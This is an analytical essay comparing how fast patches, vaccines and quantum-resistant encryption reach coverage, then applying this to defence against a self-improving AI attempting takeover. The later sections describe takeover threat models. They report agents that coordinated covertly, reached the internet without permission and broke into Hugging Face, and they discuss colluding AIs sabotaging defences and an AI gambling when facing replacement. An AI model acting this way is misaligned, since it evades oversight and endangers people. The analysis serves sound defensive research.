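Much of the work has to happen before an outbreak. Barnsley and colleagues list libraries of vaccine candidates, networks of clinics ready to run trials, faster manufacturing and better disease surveillance. Researchers also want to identify blood markers that show whether a vaccine protects people, so that trials don't have to wait for volunteers to fall ill.

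The mission therefore mainly targets time to availability, though some estimates of its benefits also assume rollout. *Pandemic preparedness and response* cites a risk model that puts the chance of another pandemic as bad as COVID-19 at 27.5% over ten years, or 8.1% if effective vaccines "are rolled out within 100 days". If that means most people have had a dose by day 100, it is far harder than having a vaccine ready by then.

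In a CEPI-funded *Lancet Global Health* study, Barnsley and colleagues estimated what the mission would have achieved against COVID-19. They used recorded excess deaths to estimate how fast the virus spread each day in each of 180 countries, excluding China. They then simulated each epidemic again with vaccination starting on 20 April 2020, 232 days earlier than it actually did, and compared the deaths up to the end of 2021.

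In the simplest scenario, each country's rollout started earlier but kept its real pace, so all three intervals became 232 days shorter and the gaps between them stayed the same. The most ambitious scenario also narrowed the gaps by assuming that every country started on 20 April, supplies never ran short, and every country reached at least 40% coverage within a year and gave boosters to 40% in the second year.

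The researchers also varied how soon governments lifted restrictions such as school closures, because countries with a vaccine would probably have reopened earlier. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| When governments lift restrictions | Deaths averted by earlier vaccines | With better manufacture and delivery too | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they really did | 8.33 million | 11.01 million | 32% |
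| Schools first, the rest over the next six months | 7.12 million | 10.30 million | 45% |
| Everything within two months of reaching a coverage target | 5.76 million | 9.20 million | 60% |

Earlier vaccines account for most of the benefit in every row, but delivery matters more when governments reopen quickly, probably because people still waiting for a dose lose the protection of the restrictions. The study doesn't show how many lives better manufacture and delivery would have saved on their own, because it tested them only in combination with an earlier vaccine.

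The figure of 8.33 million depends on manufacturing as well as quick invention. CEPI's *The 100 Days Mission* presents it as the result of having safe and effective vaccines available by April 2020. In the model, rollout starts earlier but keeps its real pace, which depended on factories that companies built or converted during the months of trials. Shortening only the trials would have left far fewer doses at the start and saved fewer lives. When the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) announced the results, Barnsley said that better infrastructure and fairer distribution would also save lives.

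More than half of the averted deaths, 4.80 million, were in lower-middle-income countries, many of which had given few doses when the delta variant struck in 2021. High-income countries would have avoided another 1.33 million deaths and low-income countries only 0.26 million. Barnsley and colleagues attribute the low-income figure to small and young populations. Slow rollouts probably contributed too, since starting 232 days sooner helps less in a country that vaccinates 6% of its people in a year.

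The paper acknowledges that earlier vaccination could have changed how the virus evolved, in either direction, and that people might have followed restrictions less strictly if they had known a vaccine was coming. These uncertainties affect the totals more than the finding that faster delivery would have saved millions more lives.

### How vaccinated people protect others

A vaccine that makes people less likely to catch or pass on a disease also protects unvaccinated people. Suppose each infected person infects three others on average when nobody is vaccinated. If half the population has had a vaccine that halves the chance of catching the disease, each infected person infects 3 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 2.25 others on average.

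The difference grows with every round of infection. Starting from one case, the fifth round has 3^5 = 243 new infections without the vaccine and 2.25^5 ≈ 58 with it. About 38 of the 58 are in unvaccinated people. Without any vaccine, the same half of the population would have had about 122 of the 243 infections, so vaccinating the other half makes them less than a third as likely to be infected in that round.

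The disease still spreads in this example because coverage is below the threshold for stopping it, and many unvaccinated people will catch it later unless they get a dose first. A vaccine that only prevents serious illness doesn't protect them. Watson and colleagues estimated that indirect protection accounted for about a fifth of the deaths that COVID-19 vaccines averted in their first year. That share would have been smaller if a variant that spreads easily among vaccinated people, such as omicron, had appeared sooner. Patches offer indirect protection mainly against worms and other attacks that use one victim to reach the next.

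Health services knew who was most at risk from COVID-19 and could vaccinate older people first, so the first 20% of doses could prevent much more than 20% of the deaths. Software patches, by contrast, usually reach laptops before the servers and routers whose loss does more damage.

### The move to quantum-resistant encryption

Most secure internet connections begin with a key exchange, in which two computers agree on a secret key over a line that others can read. Computers also use digital signatures to check who sent a message or made a program. A website's certificate, for example, is a signed statement that a particular key belongs to that site.

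The usual methods for both jobs, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers would take too long to solve. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a sufficiently large quantum computer could solve them quickly. Nobody is known to have built one. The US National Security Agency's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) describes the replacement as a family of algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. The new algorithms run on ordinary computers.

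NIST published its first three standards for post-quantum algorithms in August 2024: ML-KEM for key exchange, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. Vought (2026), the White House budget director, says in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a memorandum to US agencies, that the selection took ten years. Counting from Shor's result, time to availability was about 30 years, but the defence still came before any known attack.

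Software makers added support quickly. Google turned on a draft version of the new key exchange in Chrome in spring 2024, before the standard was final. The OpenSSL project included all three algorithms in its widely used encryption software in April 2025.

Browsers normally use ML-KEM alongside the older elliptic-curve exchange, sending the server a public value for each. If the server supports both, the two computers work out two shared secrets and mix them into the key for that session. An attacker has to break both methods to read the traffic, so a flaw discovered later in ML-KEM would leave the connection no weaker than one using the elliptic-curve exchange alone. Vought calls such combinations a stopgap because they add complexity and risks.

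In late October 2025, 14 months after the standards were published, Cloudflare reported that just over half of the connections people made to its network used the new key exchange. Browser makers and Cloudflare had switched it on for millions of users and websites, and most users had to do nothing. The figure leaves out automated traffic, company networks and websites hosted by other providers, so coverage of all encrypted traffic was probably lower.

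Certificates were much further behind. Browsers didn't yet trust any that used the new signatures, so the share of certificates using them on the public web was effectively zero. One obstacle is the size of the new signatures. An ML-DSA signature takes at least 2,400 bytes, compared with about 64 for an elliptic-curve signature, and a browser has to check several signatures each time it opens a secure connection.

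Governments have set dates for the rest of the move to quantum-resistant encryption. The table combines dates from Vought, Stern's conference slides (2026) and Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

| US government systems | What has to change | Target |
|---|---|---|
| New equipment for national security systems | Must support the new algorithms | From 1 January 2027 |
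| Most important civilian systems | Key exchange | End of 2030 |
| Most important civilian systems | Signatures | 2031 |
| All national security systems | Everything | 2031 |
| Remaining civilian systems | Everything | 2035 |

According to Mondaq, which publishes law firms' articles, a presidential directive requires all national security systems to be quantum-resistant by 2035. The NSA's own target of 2031 is stricter. The dates are goals, and agencies still have much of the groundwork to do. Vought gave civilian agencies until late October 2026 just to submit their plans, and scheduled the main inventory of their systems for 2026 and 2027.

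### The warnings of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 NSA (2026) advised the owners and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" the switch. It wrote that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use, and that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*, published the same day, adds that the discoveries do not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

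Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called for urgent action in line with its existing timelines, under which organisations should find out by 2028 what they need to change, switch the most important systems by 2031 and finish by 2035. A day after the US warning, NIST (2026) urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans, starting with high-risk systems, and said it remained confident in its new standards.

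The agencies haven't named the affected algorithms. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, who had been briefed and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) reports that researchers at the two companies found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. Both companies said the weaknesses don't affect NIST's new standards, and both brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

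If the new algorithms resist this attack, the defence was available more than two years before anyone announced the threat. Time to availability is then negative, and all the remaining exposure comes from slow adoption. For systems that can't switch yet, the NSA suggests longer versions of the old keys, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Longer keys are a mitigation in the software sense, and may be a weak one, since outsiders don't know how the undisclosed weakness changes with key length.

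Researchers could also find a weakness in the new defence. Days before the warnings, Anthropic had published separate research on attacking lattices, the mathematical structures behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Matishak and Martin quote the company as saying that the results have no practical consequences today but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". SLH-DSA doesn't depend on lattices, so it is a fallback for signatures. Vought tells agencies to build systems that let them change the algorithm through a setting, without a new software release. If a standard fails, coverage with that algorithm immediately drops to zero, and an organisation's speed depends on how easily it can switch again.

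### Why recorded data stays exposed

An attacker who records an encrypted connection keeps the key exchange as well as the message. If the attacker later learns to break the old key-exchange method, they can recover the key from the recording and read the message. Switching to a new method protects only later connections, because nobody can update the attacker's copy.

The loss therefore doesn't depend only on the share of connections still unprotected on the day the attacker succeeds. It depends on the whole period in which the attacker was recording and on how long the data stays sensitive. If attackers can break the old method from time *B*, and data has to stay secret for *x* years, the exposed amount is

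∫ S(*t*) d*t*, from *B* − *x* to *B*,

where S(*t*) is the share of traffic that still used the old method at time *t*. With steady traffic, the result is the number of years' worth of traffic that an attacker who recorded everything could read while it still mattered.

In the invented example below, the old method carries all traffic until the start of 2025, and its share then falls to zero at a constant rate. Attackers learn to break the old method at the start of 2036, after coverage has reached 100% in both cases.

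| Data has to stay secret for | Exposed if the switch ends in 2035 | Exposed if the switch ends in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | None | None |
| 5 years | 0.8 years of traffic | None |
| 10 years | 4.1 years of traffic | 1.6 years of traffic |
| 20 years | 14 years of traffic | 11.5 years of traffic |

A faster switch helps most with data that stays sensitive for five or ten years. For records that must stay secret for 20 years, such as some medical or diplomatic records, most of the exposed traffic predates 2025, so no later rollout can protect it. Attackers can store only part of the world's traffic, so actual exposure depends on whose connections they recorded.

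Signatures carry less of this risk. Someone who learns in 2036 to forge an old type of signature can't change what a computer accepted in 2026, but can deceive any device that still trusts that type. This is probably why the US target for key exchange comes before the one for signatures. That order would be harder to justify if the undisclosed weakness let attackers forge signatures without a quantum computer.

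### What can be copied, and who has to agree

| | Software patch | Vaccine | Quantum-resistant encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied at almost no cost | The patch | The genome and the design | The algorithms and the software |
| Has to be made or done each time | Testing and restarts | Doses, transport and injections | New certificates, and new hardware for some devices |
| Who has to agree | The machine's owner, or the maker if updates are automatic | Each country's regulator and each person | Whoever runs each end of the connection, and the issuers of certificates |
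| The last tenth | Forgotten copies, unsupported products and machines that people won't restart | People who refuse, can't have the vaccine or live far from a clinic | Devices with built-in keys, and old systems |

Physical production matters most for vaccines. A software maker can supply a million more customers within minutes, but a million more doses take ingredients, factory time and refrigerated transport. Quantum-resistant encryption falls between vaccines and software, because browsers could switch through an ordinary update but some security chips can't run the new algorithms.

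Vaccines and encryption also differ in whose consent they need. A health service needs agreement from each person, or from a parent, whereas one company can update millions of browsers because users have left the decision to it. But a connection can use the new key exchange only if both the browser and the server support it. If 80% of browsers and 60% of servers do, and the two are independent, only 48% of connections use it. A server's owner gains nothing from upgrading for visitors whose browsers are too old, so each side has a reason to wait for the other. Cloudflare and the browser makers overcame this because each controlled a large share of one end.

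The uncovered share is also much larger for vaccines than for patches in places where supply is short. In low-income countries, three-quarters of people still had no dose after two years, so refusal explains only part of the gap. In rich countries, where doses were plentiful, the uncovered were largely young children and people who had refused vaccination. Faster production could have helped the poor countries but would have done little in the rich ones.

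The hardest part of the encryption switch is equipment that checks its own software. When such a device starts, it uses a key fixed in its hardware to check the signature on its firmware, the built-in software that controls it. If that key belongs to an old algorithm, an attacker who can forge the signature can install any firmware, and the owner may have no way to change the key. The NSA warns that such parts may be "difficult or impossible to update after acquisition". Vought tells agencies to prioritize replacing or shutting down systems that can't support the new algorithms.

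Owners are still adding to this group. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. A controller installed in 2026 with a planned life of 15 years will still be in use in 2041, six years after the last US target date. By contrast, new machines usually come with software patches already installed, so the number of exposed systems shrinks as owners replace old ones.

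## Which interval matters against a rapidly self-improving AI?

Some researchers fear that an AI system could improve its own abilities within days or months and then try to take control from people. Against such a system, the coverage already in place on the day of the attempt would matter most, because defenders might have no time to install more. They would have more time if the AI improved more slowly, if its attack required physical steps, or if they had an AI of similar ability.

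### How fast the improvement could be

AI systems already write most of the code at the companies that build them. Once they can do all the research as well, each better system would speed up work on the next. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that software quality would then take 4.5 months to double the first time, and that each later doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today, and each doubling would take about two weeks.

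The estimate leaves out limits on computing power and data, and large training runs can take three months or more. It also rests on measurements from three areas of AI research, and in two of them the uncertainty range includes values at which progress would slow down. A rise over months is therefore better supported than one over days, though nobody has observed either.

An attack could start inside a company that develops AI. An incident that became public in July 2026 involved about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work on security tests in isolation from each other. As Chan and colleagues describe it, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. There was no human attacker, though this was not an attempt to seize power.

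### Why defences begun afterwards come too late

The loss from a single strike depends on how many systems are still unprotected when it happens, at time *T*. Against an AI that prepares in secret, *T* could be close to zero, because it is measured from when somebody notices the threat. Even with four days' warning, the rollout in Lohn and Jackson's model would reach less than 3% of systems.

Owners can't install a patch for a flaw that nobody has found, so any coverage in place before an attack has to come from defences that work without knowledge of the particular attack, such as separate networks, lists of approved programs and stocks of protective equipment. Many of these already exist, so time to availability matters little for them. The useful comparison is between their time to coverage, counted from the day defenders start, and the time left before an attempted attack.

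Seventeen months may not be enough. At the pace Qualys measured in the second half of the year after a flaw was listed, about 6% of instances would still be unfixed by then. COVID-19 vaccines reached half of the world's people 22 months after the virus's genome was published. Chan and colleagues conclude that governments must prepare in advance, because legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish.

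Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, proposes that defenders use the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its spread to prepare. At first only a few expensive models have the capability, but copying it gets cheaper until criminals can afford it. During this delay, which Toner calls an "adaptation buffer", defenders know what is coming. Better forecasts and limited restrictions on access could lengthen it.

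Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models in hacking ability by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. If owners started installing a patch at the start of that delay, at the pace Qualys reported, about 18% of instances would still be unpatched after four months and 13% after seven. The US National Academies also expect restrictions on access only to provide more time, and long-term security to depend more on resilience.

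Toner limits the argument for adaptation to misuse by people and is much less confident that adaptation would work against an AI takeover. The buffer is the delay between the first model with a capability and its cheap copies, so defenders would have no buffer if the first model were the attacker. Toner also doubts that adaptation would prevent disaster if AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived within a few years.

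### Physical steps and rival AIs

An AI takeover may need factories, robots or weapons as well as software. Chan and colleagues point out that even an AI far better than people at research would have to wait for experiments, build supply chains for special materials and perhaps comply with regulations. These steps would give defenders time, and people could notice some of them. Biological weapons are an exception, because a virus spreads by itself but people have to distribute a vaccine.

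In one branch of *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, an AI uses biological weapons to silently infect almost everyone in 2030 and then kills them. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can fill fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, air filters and germ-killing lamps.

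Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, rapid warning of infections threefold, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together that makes 18, which Buterin considers enough to stop even measles. But the estimate depends on coverage. Measles infects about 15 people per case when nobody is immune. If the measures cut infection 18-fold for people who have them and do nothing for the rest, the share who need them is

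(1 − 1/15) / (1 − 1/18) = 98.8%.

For a disease in which each case infects three people, the threshold is 71%. Having the technology by 2030 would be of limited use if 10% of people still lacked it.

Buterin's reply also depends on how far behind the second-strongest AI is. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that the ratio between the leader and its rivals stays the same if every AI grows exponentially, but widens if the growth rate itself rises. The table uses Chan and colleagues' growth formula to calculate how much it widens. It gives the leader's software quality as a multiple of that of a rival assumed to follow the same path a few months later.

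| Time since the acceleration began | Rival 3 months behind | Rival 6 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 12 months | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| 17 months | 10 | 35 |

With steady doubling every 4.5 months, the multiples would stay at 1.6 and 2.5. The last row is the least reliable, because the formula reaches infinity after 19 months and real limits would take effect before then.

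In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025), who co-wrote the scenario, thinks a six-month lead is probably too big for defenders to overcome. Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of each other, but expects the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to delay a company by more than that. Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI takeoff, replied in the comments that a takeover and the building of physical defences would both take years, so six months should matter little. The table supports Kokotajlo's worry for attacks through software, which can succeed within hours. Davidson's point is stronger for attacks that need factories.

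The current gap is also probably wider than AISI's figure of 4 to 7 months. That figure compares open models with closed ones, but AI companies use their newest systems internally before releasing them.

Abram Demski raised a different objection under Kokotajlo's post. He argued that the defences would come from the most capable AIs, which could build poor versions or none if they were working together against people. Davidson suggested asking an AI for its 50 best ideas for defence and comparing them with a list from human experts, since a missing idea would be suspicious. Kokotajlo doubted that employees would agree on which omissions were suspicious. Lukas Finnveden added that several untrustworthy AIs might join forces. Davidson answered that one of them might betray the others in return for a deal with people.

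None of them had direct evidence. The Hugging Face incident gives some support to Finnveden's worry, because agents that were meant to work separately cooperated without instructions to do so. The agents all belonged to one company, though, and AIs from competing companies might behave differently.

### Why faster patching never closes every flaw

An AI that wants to get into a system doesn't have to rely on one flaw. Suppose attackers find 10 new flaws a month in the software a company uses, and each stays open for 3 months on average. The number open at any moment is

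10 × 3 = 30.

The number of open flaws equals the rate of new ones times the average time each stays open, as long as both the rate and the average are steady. The average is a mean, so a few neglected flaws can dominate it. If a company closes nine flaws out of ten within a week and the tenth after 28 months, the average is about 3 months.

The next table uses the same rule. The last column assumes that attackers find flaws independently of each other.

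| New flaws a month (invented) | Average time open | Open at any moment | Chance that at least one is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 months | 30 | almost 100% |
| 10 | 1 week | 2.3 | 90% |
| 10 | 1 day | 0.33 | 28% |
| 100 | 1 day | 3.3 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 1 day | 33 | almost 100% |

Patching faster reduces the number of open flaws in proportion, but an attacker who finds flaws ten times as fast cancels out a tenfold improvement. To keep the chance of having an open flaw at 5%, the company would have to close each flaw in an average of 4 hours if the attacker finds 10 a month, and 22 minutes if the attacker finds 100 a month.

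A flaw is also open before defenders know about it, and no rollout can shorten that period. The WinRAR flaw, for example, was open for 247 days on average, 110 of them before disclosure. If attackers found 10 such flaws a month, about 82 would be open at any moment. Installing every patch on the day of disclosure would still leave 37 open.

Attackers might eventually run out of flaws, but Lohn and Jackson suggest that this could take a long time. They modelled the number of flaws found in a program in week *t* of a search as

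*R*(*t*) = *C* × *t*^(−α),

where *C* is the number found in the first week and α measures how quickly the search dries up. Simple automated testing, which feeds a program random variations of its usual input, has an α between 2 and 4 and finds almost nothing after a few months. For people competing for rewards, α is about 0.4 and *C* about 6, so they still find 1.2 flaws a week after a year and 0.5 a week after ten years. With a tenth of that α, an AI that is better at finding the difficult flaws would still find almost 5 a week after ten years.

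Lohn and Jackson acknowledge that real programs have a finite number of flaws, but their calculation suggests that a creative attacker could keep finding new ones for years. They also conclude that a defender who wants to clear a program of flaws before release gains more from a fast search than from a creative one.

### Removing whole classes of flaw

Defenders can also lower the rate at which flaws appear. Many serious flaws are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes data outside the space reserved for it. Some programming languages prevent nearly all such errors, leaving few to find even for an attacker who searches ten times as fast. Developers can use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. They can also run risky code in a sandbox, which helps keep a successful attack from reaching the rest of the machine.

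Buterin expects methods like these to favour defenders strongly in the end, because developers would use AI to find the flaws in their programs before release, leaving few for attackers to find. He names two exceptions. Some flaws come from a mistaken idea of what the program should do, and proving that the program meets a wrong specification won't catch them. Developers of less important software may also use the savings to write more code instead of safer code.

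Mozilla made 271 fixes in one version of Firefox, which suggests the idea can work for a company that controls its own code. The backlog in open-source software suggests slower progress elsewhere.

Suppose safer methods prevent 90% of new flaws, which cuts the rate from 10 a month to 1. If each flaw takes 3 months to close, an average of 3 are open at any moment. If the company also closes each flaw within a week, the average falls to 0.23, and the chance that at least one is open is about 21%. Neither improvement would have been enough alone, but their effects multiply because the average number of open flaws is the rate of new flaws times the time each stays open.

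The difficulty is time to coverage. Memory errors fell from about three-quarters of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to about a quarter in 2024, after Google began writing much of its new code in safer languages. That is quick progress for such a large system, but it took five years, and phones that no longer get updates still run the old code. AI could speed up the rewriting, but owners would still have to install the new code.

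Coverage grows even more slowly for equipment with built-in software. If owners replace a tenth of the original machines each year, a safer design reaches about 14% of them after 17 months, half after 5 years and 95% after 9.5 years.

### Does an attacker need one gap or particular assets?

Even very high coverage may seem pointless if a determined attacker can nearly always find an opening, as in the earlier example of a company with 500 machines. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), by the US think tank CNAS, adds that the most capable AI takes a lot of computing power to run, so defenders may be unable to afford it for every system they own, while an attacker can concentrate it on a few.

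An AI that gets into one machine is still far from taking control of a society. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five kinds of infrastructure that an out-of-control AI would depend on: data centres, networks, robots, production and power. To operate worldwide, it would need all five, though some of them would be enough for it to survive in one region.

The AI's chance of success depends on how many systems it needs. Suppose there are 1,000 data centres, each with an independent 1% chance of being open to attack. The chance that at least one is open is 99.996%. But if the AI needs 100 of them, its chance is practically zero, because only about 10 are open on average. If all 1,000 run the same management software, however, one flaw can open them together, and the AI's chance of getting 100 rises to 1%. High coverage therefore gives less protection than it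 seems to if the AI needs many systems and they share a weakness.

There is good reason to weight each system in the coverage measure by the harm its loss would allow. If system *i* has weight *w*ᵢ, weighted coverage is the total weight of the protected systems divided by the total weight of all exposed systems.

| Systems (invented) | Number | Coverage | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office computers | 9,500 | 99% | 1 |
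| Computers that control power, laboratories or data centres | 500 | 60% | 100 |

Ordinary coverage is 97%, but weighted coverage is 66%. Protecting the last 95 office computers would raise weighted coverage only to 66.4%, whereas protecting 100 more of the control computers would raise it to 83%. The weights are a matter of judgement, and if each control computer had a weight of 10, weighted coverage would start at 86%.

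Buterin and Gruetzemacher both support this kind of priority, but for different assets. Buterin would first protect the systems that keep people alive, and give politicians, officials and key company staff AI tools that help them recognise manipulation. Gruetzemacher concentrates on what the AI needs. Robots would stop working unless a facility under human control regularly renewed their permission, and every large power source would have a physical shutdown switch that nobody could override through a network. These measures can't guarantee that people stay in control, but Gruetzemacher argues that they could make recovery possible, though with extreme losses, in some situations where it would otherwise be impossible.

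### How well would the protected assets hold?

Safeguards protect key assets better if they don't depend on outsmarting the AI. The RAND paper *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* suggests basing them on physical and mathematical limits that would bind even a superintelligent system. A physical switch is a good example. Disconnecting a machine from all networks is weaker, because people still carry data in and out. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, is thought to have reached them on USB drives.

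Cryptography also depends partly on problems that nobody has proved hard. If a robot's permission system used one of the algorithms that prompted the warnings of December 2026, an AI that knew the algorithm's weakness might be able to forge the permission.

An AI may not need to break into anything if people give it access. Kokotajlo worries mainly about an untrustworthy AI that both its developer and the US government trust. Kokotajlo argues that France could have a power grid that no AI can hack and still lose a war against robots that such an AI had built in the United States and China. Buterin's defences have three preconditions that address part of this problem. Local authorities outside the AI's control must run physical security, the AI must be unable to disable everyone's defences at once, and it must not control public information so completely that nobody tries to resist. Buterin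 thinks the first may or may not hold, depending on choices governments make in the next few years.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, consider a slower loss of control, in which companies, governments and armies hand decisions to AI because it seems more efficient. They sort possible responses into avoiding a harmful use (such as by limiting automated decisions in critical roles), defending against it (such as through human approval and audits) and remedying the damage (such as by removing AI systems that decide badly). Patches would not help here, because the AI already has permission to act. Coverage would mean the share of important decisions that people can still check and reverse.

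That approach leaves time to adjust while change is gradual. But Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond, and that some damage may be permanent. In a sudden takeover, the remedies might never become available, so more would depend on defences already in place.

Buterin and Gruetzemacher also hope that strong defences would discourage an AI from trying, because it couldn't be sure of success. Nobody knows how such a system would weigh the risk. Gruetzemacher notes that an AI that expects to be replaced soon might take big risks anyway.

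A shutdown switch protects people only if someone is willing to use it. Cutting the power to stop an AI would also shut down hospitals and water pumps and disrupt food supplies, possibly for billions of people. Gruetzemacher therefore counts reserves of food, medicine and backup power as part of the defence, because officials are more likely to order a shutdown in time if they expect it to be survivable.

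Current coverage is worst on many of the systems that would get the highest weights, such as servers, network equipment and industrial controllers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls efforts to make society more resilient to AI "uneven and largely untested", although it considers some measures, such as plans for responding to cyberattacks, relatively mature. Gruetzemacher proposes that experts list every assumption that regaining control depends on, so that engineers can secure them one by one. It isn't clear which organisation could do this.
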